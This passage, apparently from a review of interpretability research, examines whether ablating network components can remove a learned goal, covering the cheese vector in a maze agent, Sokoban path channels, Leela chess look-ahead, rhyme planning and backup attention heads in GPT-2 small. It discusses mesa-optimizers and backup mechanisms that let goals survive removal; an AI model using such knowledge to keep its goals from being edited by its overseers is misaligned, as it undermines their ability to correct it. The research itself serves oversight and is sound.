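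These results resemble those of the invented networks in which two copies supply the same criterion. A strong signal in one channel is enough to attract the mouse, but removing one channel's signal has little effect because the others still carry it. The results do not show whether the channels' effects add up or whether any one channel would be enough at a normal strength, since +5.5 is far outside the normal range. Zeroing the channels in growing groups and recording the action probabilities each time would help distinguish these possibilities.

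### Subtracting the cheese vector

The intervention that came closest to ending the pursuit of cheese did not use the list of channels at all. Let h(cheese, s) stand for all 32,768 activations in the layer when the mouse is at square s, and h(no cheese, s) for the same activations after the cheese has gone from the maze. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" with the mouse at its starting square,

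v = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start),

and subtracted it at every step of the mouse's walk.

In 100 mazes, this reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually went to the top right instead, and did so competently. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same activations made its movements incoherent, so general damage did not cause the effect.

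Subtracting the vector v may have worked so much better than zeroing channel 55 because v covers the whole layer, though this is an inference. Everything that the later layers receive has to pass through these 128 channels. At the starting square, subtracting v from h(cheese, start) leaves exactly h(no cheese, start), so the later layers compute what they would have computed in a maze without cheese. This removes every copy of the cheese signal, including copies that nobody has identified. Elsewhere in the maze the match is only approximate, because v was computed with the mouse at the start. To test this explanation, one could subtract only the part of v in the eleven channels, then only the part in the other 117, and compare the effects.

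The method needs a copy of the maze without the cheese, and the resulting vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. The mouse stops responding to cheese in one place but keeps its general tendency to seek cheese.

This also helps to explain why adding the cheese vector had no effect. If the vector contained a general drive towards cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. Mini and colleagues think that subtracting the vector probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. If so, adding it would make little difference, because the network already detects the cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese, but in others the behaviour differed, so the account is incomplete.

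A second vector, for the top-right corner, had the opposite asymmetry. To compute it, Mini and colleagues edited each maze so that a path reached higher into the corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. They suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it, but subtracting the vector should then have lowered it.

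Another explanation, again an inference, is that the corner vector omits most of the goal. The subtraction cancels everything the two mazes have in common, including any standing tendency the network has to go up and to the right.

Removing one goal therefore left another intact, along with all the skill needed to pursue it. Someone who measured only whether the mouse still went to the cheese would have recorded a complete success. Mini and colleagues could suppress the pursuit of cheese, which training was meant to produce, but subtracting a vector did not suppress the unintended pursuit of the corner.

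### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In an earlier experiment, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020, *Understanding RL Vision*) measured how much of a behaviour survives when one feature is removed from a network. They trained an agent to play CoinRun and found directions in one layer's activations that corresponded to objects in the game, such as buzzsaws and enemies moving left. They then edited the next layer's weights so that a chosen direction no longer affected it. The calculation is the same as in directional ablation, except that it permanently alters the weights. Each direction nearly coincided with a single channel, so the edit amounted to disconnecting that channel.

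They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed. Converted from percentages to numbers of levels, the results were:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 37 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 1,276 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 36 | 469 | 97 | 7 |
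| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 3,220 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The edits were very specific. The first edit raised failures from buzzsaws more than thirtyfold and did not increase any other kind of failure. The second also raised failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction during a level.

The last row shows the effect of complete removal, a comparison that most ablation experiments lack. Making the buzzsaws invisible added 3,183 failures, whereas the edit added 1,239, or about 39% as many. Without this comparison, the edit's thirtyfold increase in failures would look like nearly total blindness to buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

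Hilton and colleagues had also designed their network to be easy to interpret. They used five convolutional layers instead of twelve and left out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. This concentrated the object features in one layer. If a duplicate buzzsaw detector survives even there, duplicates are likely to be at least as much of a problem in the mouse's network, which has skip connections and three times as many convolutional layers.

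Skip connections can make a whole layer dispensable. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a similar maze agent whose layers multiply two filtered versions of the image together. Linear probes could detect cheese at one chosen position almost perfectly from the output of nearly every convolutional stage. When Oozeer and colleagues removed the last convolutional layer's entire contribution, the agent still solved the 20 test mazes but took more steps on average. The skip connection probably carried the cheese's location around the missing layer, since a probe on that layer's own contribution scored only 40 out of 100, while a probe on the sum of the contribution and the skip connection scored 100.

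### A location or a criterion?

The eleven channels carry the location of a candidate goal. The selection criterion determines whether the mouse prefers the cheese or the corner in a given maze. Several results suggest that this criterion lies later in the network or is spread across it, and that the interventions did not change it.

When Mini and colleagues copied activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually ignored the false location and went to the top right, but it often ignores real cheese at the bottom right too. Some later part of the network apparently still used the location, and treated the false one much as it treats a real one. The single-activation edit also suggests that the mouse still tends to pursue whatever channel 55 marks, since changing one number in that channel can send it to an empty square.

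The distinction may be less clear in such a simple agent, however. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of "goal-motivation circuits", and the criterion for cheese might be just how strongly later layers turn a positive value in these channels into steps towards the cheese. If so, permanently silencing every channel that carries the cheese's location would stop the pursuit as effectively as removing the criterion would. The two would differ only if the network could detect the cheese by some other route, as Hilton and colleagues' agent could with buzzsaws. An agent that had lost the criterion would still not head for the cheese it detected that way.

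*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town on an agent that must choose among several targets. The agent plays Heist, a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the keys or the gem, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. This preference is a ranking of candidates, so it is closer to a selection criterion than the location of one piece of cheese is.

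The thesis found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, and found no separate channels for each object. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way in both cases. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* suggests an explanation for the switch to green: the activations normally rise as the agent collects objects, so raising them all imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. If so, the edit changed the agent's choice by giving later layers false information about its progress, and did not affect the ranking itself. The study also cautions that such a large shift may work through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

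Setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range, gave more direct evidence. Doing this for one region of the maze made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was in it. Zeroing a set of 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this every time, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. Ablating these channels can keep the agent out of a region, but because they serve all four targets, there is no obvious way to use them to remove only one target.

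An agent may also have no representation of its goal, in which case there is nothing for an ablation to remove. *Searching for Goals* examined an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely next goals no better than probes on the raw input, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued.

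Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward. These weights may evaluate how attractive each action is for a particular goal, which would make them a selection criterion, or they may just strengthen reflexes the agent already had. The study does not establish which.

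The experiment added goals and did not remove any, so it does not show that deleting such weights would stop the agent from pursuing a goal. The results suggest that this agent has separate sets of weights for particular goals and no shared set that could work for any goal. That is a problem for Wentworth's proposal to rewrite the goal of a general search process, but less of a problem for ablation.

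## Learned planning in Sokoban, chess and rhyming verse

A network that plans has to propose candidate plans, score them, and store the chosen one while carrying it out. An ablation could target the parts that do any of these, but only the scoring is the selection criterion. If an ablation erases one candidate or one stored plan, the network may produce another that serves the same goal.

Researchers have found some of these parts in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, play chess or write rhyming couplets. They understand the Sokoban network best.

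### How a Sokoban network builds a path

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse until each box stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million weights and is recurrent, which means it carries some activations, called its hidden state, from one move to the next. It runs through three convolutional layers three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each the size of the board. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes, and nobody programmed a search into it.

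Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes to predict the network's future moves from its hidden state. The probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction made the box go that way in 49.3% of cases. Some of the edits failed because the new direction would have left the box stuck. When success with any of the three other directions counted, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network therefore had a plan and used it, but the researchers found no mechanism for comparing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

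A year later Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the probes were unnecessary. Of the 96 channels, 59 show the plan directly. A high value at one square of a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels, and they worked out from the weights how the network fills them:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the level activate short path segments beside each box and each target.
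2. Extension kernels, small grids of weights that pass activation to neighbouring squares, lengthen the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a path mostly turns when it cannot continue.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along a path that has hit a wall, which weakens the path until an alternative can replace it.
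4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon eliminates the weaker. This is a winner-takes-all mechanism.
5. Other channels pick out the step that applies at the agent's own square, and the final layers turn it into a move.

The first three steps generate candidates, and the fourth selects among them. The path channels hold both the unfinished candidates and the finished plan, so ablating these channels affects both.

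### What the Sokoban ablations removed

To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory. At each move they set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed it from the latest observation alone. The channel could still respond to the board but could not carry a plan forward. On levels of medium difficulty, the results were:

| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate relative to the intact network |
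|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The network still solved a good share of the levels after losing its stored plan, probably because it could start a new path from the board at every move. The loss affects long plans most, since they take more time to build than one move allows.

The middle row also suggests that the network's several channels for each direction are not interchangeable, although they look like duplicates. Erasing the memory of 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) caused 72% of the full fall. If the other 22 could have replaced them, the fall would have been much smaller. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons for the extra channels. Activation moves only one square per convolution, so channels in different layers let a path grow several squares within one move. Some channels also hold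 pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead while others hold nearer ones, which matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Similar labels on two components are therefore weak evidence that either could replace the other.

Editing the plan has a different effect from erasing its memory. By changing the box channels directly, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of 10,000 tested moves. But such changes tend not to last. When researchers in the 2024 study forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. An observer who saw only the forced move might have thought the goal had changed, but the next few moves would have shown that it hadn't.

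Two further experiments interfered with how the network discards paths. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at wall squares positive, which blocked step 3. On one large level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the edit stopped a path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The edit damaged how the network identifies possible moves but did not change how it chooses among them.

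Only the second experiment disabled the network's choice among paths while leaving its ability to generate them intact. On a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, down then right or right then down, the unedited network activates both and soon drops one. When Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the weights that connect the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active. The choice therefore depends on those weights. But they tested this on one specially constructed level and report no solve rate for the edited network. Since both routes led to the same target, even a random choice between them would have got the box there.

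### Where the Sokoban network keeps its preferences

The winner-takes-all mechanism favours the path with the stronger activation, but it is not itself the selection criterion, because something else makes that path stronger. The network usually takes short routes, for instance, and Taufeeque and colleagues tested why. They placed two partly built paths in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with the higher activation. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one.

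The network therefore favors whichever path connects first and most strongly. Short paths normally win because they take less time to build. No component scores length, and disabling the winner-takes-all mechanism would leave in place the extension kernels and much of the preference for short routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels work somewhat like a learned value function, an internal estimate of how good each action is. They also argue that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches. The activations do carry information along a path about whether it is good or bad, and they determine which of the competing paths is chosen. However, they do not reflect the 0.1-point penalty that training imposed on every step. Scoring paths and building them are also so closely linked that the network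 may have no separate part that could be called "the criterion".

This fits the objection to Wentworth's proposal, which is that the mechanism generating the candidates may already favour the goal. In this network, the goal enters at step 1, where paths start from the targets. Cutting the weights that start those paths, along with any other channels that mark targets, would make more sense as a way to end the pursuit of targets than disabling the winner-takes-all mechanism. The network might then push boxes along valid routes that lead nowhere in particular. This is an inference from the wiring that the experiments above do not test.

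### Making plans travel further

One edit improved the network. Its final layers accept only one board size, but researchers can run it on boards larger than 10 by 10 by replacing those layers with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state. The network often fails there because the activation fades as a path grows, since training made the kernels only as strong as small boards required.

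Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The original network could solve a zigzag level up to 15 by 15, and the edited network could solve it up to 25 by 25. On a level that requires backtracking, the original succeeded at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30, while the edited network succeeded at 40 by 40.

An invented example shows why a small factor has a large effect. Suppose each step along a path preserves 80% of the activation, so about 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share preserved per step to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise the share per step to 112%, so the signal would grow with every step. The real network is more complicated, but it becomes unstable in a similar way. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix gives 1.2 and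 shows that at 1.4 the plan on the 40-by-40 level gets stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere on the board.

The edit strengthened the mechanism that builds paths, which made the network better at pursuing the same goal.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which receives one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A similar Leela network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The network in the paper is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, and it treats the 64 squares as a language model treats tokens. It tends to store information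 about a move at the square where the piece lands.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much smaller one does not. In one, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the checkmate, so a network that looks ahead should use information about the third move when it chooses the first.

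They measured each intervention by how much it reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A reduction of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, but it takes a move at 95% only to 81%, so a large reduction may not change which move the network plays.

To locate the information, researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. Unsurprisingly, the squares of the first move and of the alteration also matter. The most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

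The researchers then replaced the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359. It often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head's attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, which determine how much information passes between them. Zeroing the entry for this route reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together.

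That is a large effect for one number, but in most of the puzzles the reduction was smaller than 1.5. Jenner and colleagues also tried a broader ablation. Leela has 78 heads that follow the movements of a knight, bishop or rook. They took only the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information these heads carry out of that move's square. In the example, the network could still represent the rook's move but would have had trouble registering that it gives checkmate. The broader ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Ablating the heads for other pieces, or using a random square, had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

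These ablations removed information about what a candidate move leads to. A criterion that favours checkmate could have remained intact but no longer received the information that checkmate was available. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for information about later moves and found weak but measurable information about the seventh. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves, but its importance depends on the type of position. In three-move puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, replacing L12H12's output reduced the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any group of three-move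 puzzles. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

Another head in the same layer, L12H17, has a similar function in certain longer lines, but it responds more when the line does not end in checkmate, whereas L12H12 responds more when it does. Cruz suggests that the heads may complement each other, which would mean that they handle different cases rather than one serving as a backup for the other. Joint ablation could distinguish these possibilities by showing whether L12H17 does more in checkmate positions once L12H12 is removed.

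Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the landing square of one line's first move made the other line more likely. Disrupting the landing square of its third move often had the same effect, which is good evidence that the expected continuation of each line affects the choice between them. This is also a clear case of losing a candidate, because disrupting one good line shifts probability to the other.

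### A preference that overrides the calculation

It is harder to tell from log odds what the network can still do after such interventions. Jenner and colleagues do not report how well the ablated network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide a partial answer in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer, which amounts to zeroing everything the later layers add. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move came first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

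Look-ahead works normally in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles in which they could detect look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the single L12H12 entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the other 70%, the move stayed first without that entry, so other parts of the network presumably also supported it.

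The override seems to result from a preference for safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. They then computed a direction in the activations that increases the weight on reducing those threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions had a much smaller effect.

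Of the chess experiments, this one comes closest to a selection criterion. The candidate moves and the calculation behind them were already present, and weakening a preference changed which move the network chose. But the intervention was a push of fixed size, not an ablation, so it may have reversed the preference instead of removing it. Sandmann and colleagues also do not identify the components that implement the caution.

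Removing the whole last layer is a cruder alternative. The override is concentrated there, since the network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after that layer's attention heads and fails them only after its MLP. But without its last layer, the network is rated 1,670 in the paper's tournament, compared with 2,268 for the full network. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about 3 points in 100 games against the full network. The last layer contributes a lot of chess skill as well as the caution, so ablating it causes general damage.

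Leela may also have a second standard for judging moves. Besides the output that chooses moves, the network has one that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this second output gives a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after Leela's chosen move. One network can evidently contain two conflicting evaluations, and disabling one would leave the other available to any later component that can read it.

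### A planned rhyme and its replacement

In a language model, the candidates can be single words. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line that ended in "rabbit". A signal for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that signal, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

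The suppression removed one candidate word, but whatever mechanism selects words that rhyme with "grab it" still worked and selected the next suitable word. Suppressing "habit" as well would probably bring up a third word, if the model has one. To remove the criterion, a researcher would have to remove the signal for the rhyming sound itself. If that worked, the second line should still be grammatical and make sense, but rhyme no more often than by chance.

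In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the Claude result qualitative and use simpler methods to test for similar planning in many models. They could change which rhyme a model produced, for example to words ending in "-ight", by adding a vector to its activations (steering). Many words share a rhyme sound, so this is closer to editing the selection criterion than suppressing a single word is. But it still replaces one criterion with another rather than removing it, and a model that follows an added signal might not depend on that signal in normal use.

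Many models apparently do not rely on information at the line break to produce the coming rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could read information about the rhyme at the line break in all three families, but replacing activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. In that model, the decisive signal is at the first line's rhyme word in the earlier layers and moves to the line break around layer 30.

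The effect of an ablation therefore depends heavily on where and when it is done. In the other models, removing the signal at the line break should have little effect, even though a probe can find it there. In Gemma-3-27B, an ablation at the line break in an early layer might also fail, because the first line stays in the context and the model could easily recover the signal from its rhyme word later.

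### What each intervention looks like from outside

The interventions reached different parts of the three planners, and their visible effects differ accordingly.

| Intervention | Part it reached | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku | One candidate | The line ends in "habit", which also rhymes |
| Disrupting one of two good lines in Leela (Cruz) | One candidate | The other line becomes more likely |
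| Zeroing one entry of L12H12 (Jenner and colleagues) | Information used to score a candidate | The correct move becomes less likely, by a large amount in over 10% of puzzles |
| Erasing the memory of the path channels (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The stored plan and unfinished candidates | The solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Cutting the weights between two directions (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The choice among candidates | Two paths stay active on one level |
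| Steering Leela against caution (Sandmann and colleagues) | A preference used in scoring | Leela solves 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles |

When another candidate takes over, the network achieves the goal about as often as before, in a slightly different way. Someone who recorded only whether the couplet rhymed, and not which word the network used, would have concluded that suppressing "rabbit" did nothing. If researchers suppress several candidates in turn and the replacements still serve the same goal, the criterion has survived.

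When a network falls back on simpler heuristics, it can still handle easy cases but fails at hard ones. The 2024 Sokoban study found a similar pattern without any ablation. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the agent pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. It stopped making this mistake when the researchers gave it six extra rounds of computation before its first move. An agent that loses its ability to plan might also push boxes too early. Its solve rate on hard levels would collapse, which could look like the loss of its goal even though it was still pushing boxes onto targets.

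If ablation removed the criterion, the agent should still move boxes along long, valid routes on both easy and hard levels, but leave them on targets no more often than on other squares. None of these experiments produced that pattern.

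## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, and how to find them

When researchers suppressed one good chess line or one rhyming word, another candidate took its place. The components that choose among candidates can also replace one another. This is best documented in GPT-2 small, on a task much simpler than planning. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

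This mechanism for choosing a word is not a goal, and it does not resemble a preference that the network carries from one situation to another. It is still the best-documented case of backup, because researchers know which heads normally perform the task, which heads take over when those are ablated, and roughly how much each group contributes before and after the ablation. Nobody has mapped a goal in a network in nearly as much detail.

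### How the network arrives at "Mary"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the choice to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This is the same kind of margin as in the invented examples, with "Mary" as option A. The margin averaged 3.56, and the network preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences.

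The heads carry out a simple rule: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

1. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
2. Two previous token heads and four induction heads detect the same repetition by another route. A previous token head copies information about a word to the position after it. An induction head uses that information to find what followed the current word the last time it occurred.
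3. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
4. Three name movers, working at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the network avoid confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily. The remaining eight of the 26 heads are the backups.

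The two names are the candidates here, and the signal from the S-inhibition heads is the nearest thing to a selection criterion, because the name movers copy whichever name it leaves them. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the S-inhibition heads the outputs they would have had on altered sentences. They found two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name it is. Let p be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. Let t be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it names Mary. The margin was then close to

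2.31p + 0.99t.

Reversing both signals gave a measured margin of −3.16, so the network favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary". This experiment doesn't show what the network would do with no signal, because it reversed the signals instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, and the ablated network could have gone on using it. Changing which sentences they averaged over was enough to avoid this constant signal problem.

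### The network without its name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, heads that had contributed little before were now among the main contributors. They kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

Only four of these eight heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may have produced the backup heads, but they did not test this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work when any one part is missing.

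Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation on a single template, where the intact model's margin was 2.57. They compared the effect of ablating each head alone with the effect of ablating the heads together.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the single effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

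Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. If each group is treated as one component, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two groups' separate effects, or 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

The joint ablation still did not end the behaviour. A margin of about 1.27 was left, and the network preferred the right name 71% of the time, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. One reason may be that the eight backups account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues added up each group's direct contribution to the margin:

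| Group | Intact network | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The 133 heads outside the documented circuit branch compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. Some of this compensation must come from the negative name movers, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads oppose the correct name less once the name movers are removed, and that one of them starts to support it.

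Zeroing the S-inhibition heads, which come earlier in the network, lowered the margin by 1.31, as much as ablating all eleven name movers and backups and more than four times as much as ablating the name movers alone. In this case, disrupting the heads that rank the candidates took far fewer ablations than disrupting the heads that act on the ranking. About half the margin still remained, so something else in the network also distinguishes the two names.

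Wang and colleagues had their own evidence that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. The circuit retains 87% of the intact margin when everything else is ablated. If it were also complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should reduce the margin by the same amount in both. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for sets that would make the two margins differ most, they found some with a difference of as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

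A smaller circuit, without backup heads or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the intact model's margin, while the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. Someone who judged circuits only by how well they reproduce the behaviour would therefore choose the smaller one and miss the backup heads.

### Ranking heads by growth

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that push the output towards the correct name, which requires knowing the correct answer and how a name mover expresses it. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, doesn't require this knowledge, but it does require a primary set, the components whose backups the researcher wants to find. In GPT-2 small the primary set is the three name movers, which leaves 141 heads as possible backups.

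1. Run the intact network on the prompts and record the logits of every word in its vocabulary.
2. Ablate one possible backup, record how the logits change, and restore it. Do this for all 141.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again. These are the new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each possible backup in turn and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
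5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is

E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

averaged over the prompts, where vᵢ is the change in the logit of word i, pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives that word, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A shift that moves every logit by the same amount has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves all the probabilities as they were. Changes to words that the network would hardly ever produce count for little.

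The subtraction in step 5 matters because many heads are important whether or not the primary set is present. Suppose, for simplicity, that the size of a change is the square of the change in the margin. The backup in the invented example had an effect of 0 in the intact network and 1.6 after the main copy was removed, so its score is 1.6² − 0² = 2.56. A head with an effect of 1 in both conditions scores 1² − 1² = 0, and so does a head that never has an effect.

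After the first pass through the prompts, the procedure needs 283 more, and it runs in a few seconds on one GPU. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it takes about six minutes.

The proof that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can look the same in the intact network uses a very small example. Let the relevant part of the output be

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, is irrelevant and does not appear in the formula. Both b and n are 1 in the intact network. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and the output's slope with respect to b, which is 1 − q, is 0. The same is true of n, so no score based on these numbers can tell the two apart. Once q is 0, the output equals b, and ablating b takes it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still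 does nothing.

The backup in this example is fully active from the start, although nothing downstream depends on it yet. A researcher therefore could not find it by looking for components that switch on, either.

The proof covers a perfectly silent backup and scores that consider one component at a time. Real backups are easier to detect. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small together already contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact network, and comparing heads with one another there can reveal a good deal.

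### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues measured each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
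| Size of the effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the best gradient-based score, it rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

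Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with an ROC-AUC of 0.941 can still place other heads above many of them. The top eight heads in this ranking include four backups, so ablating those eight would leave half of the documented backups in place. The top twenty include about six.

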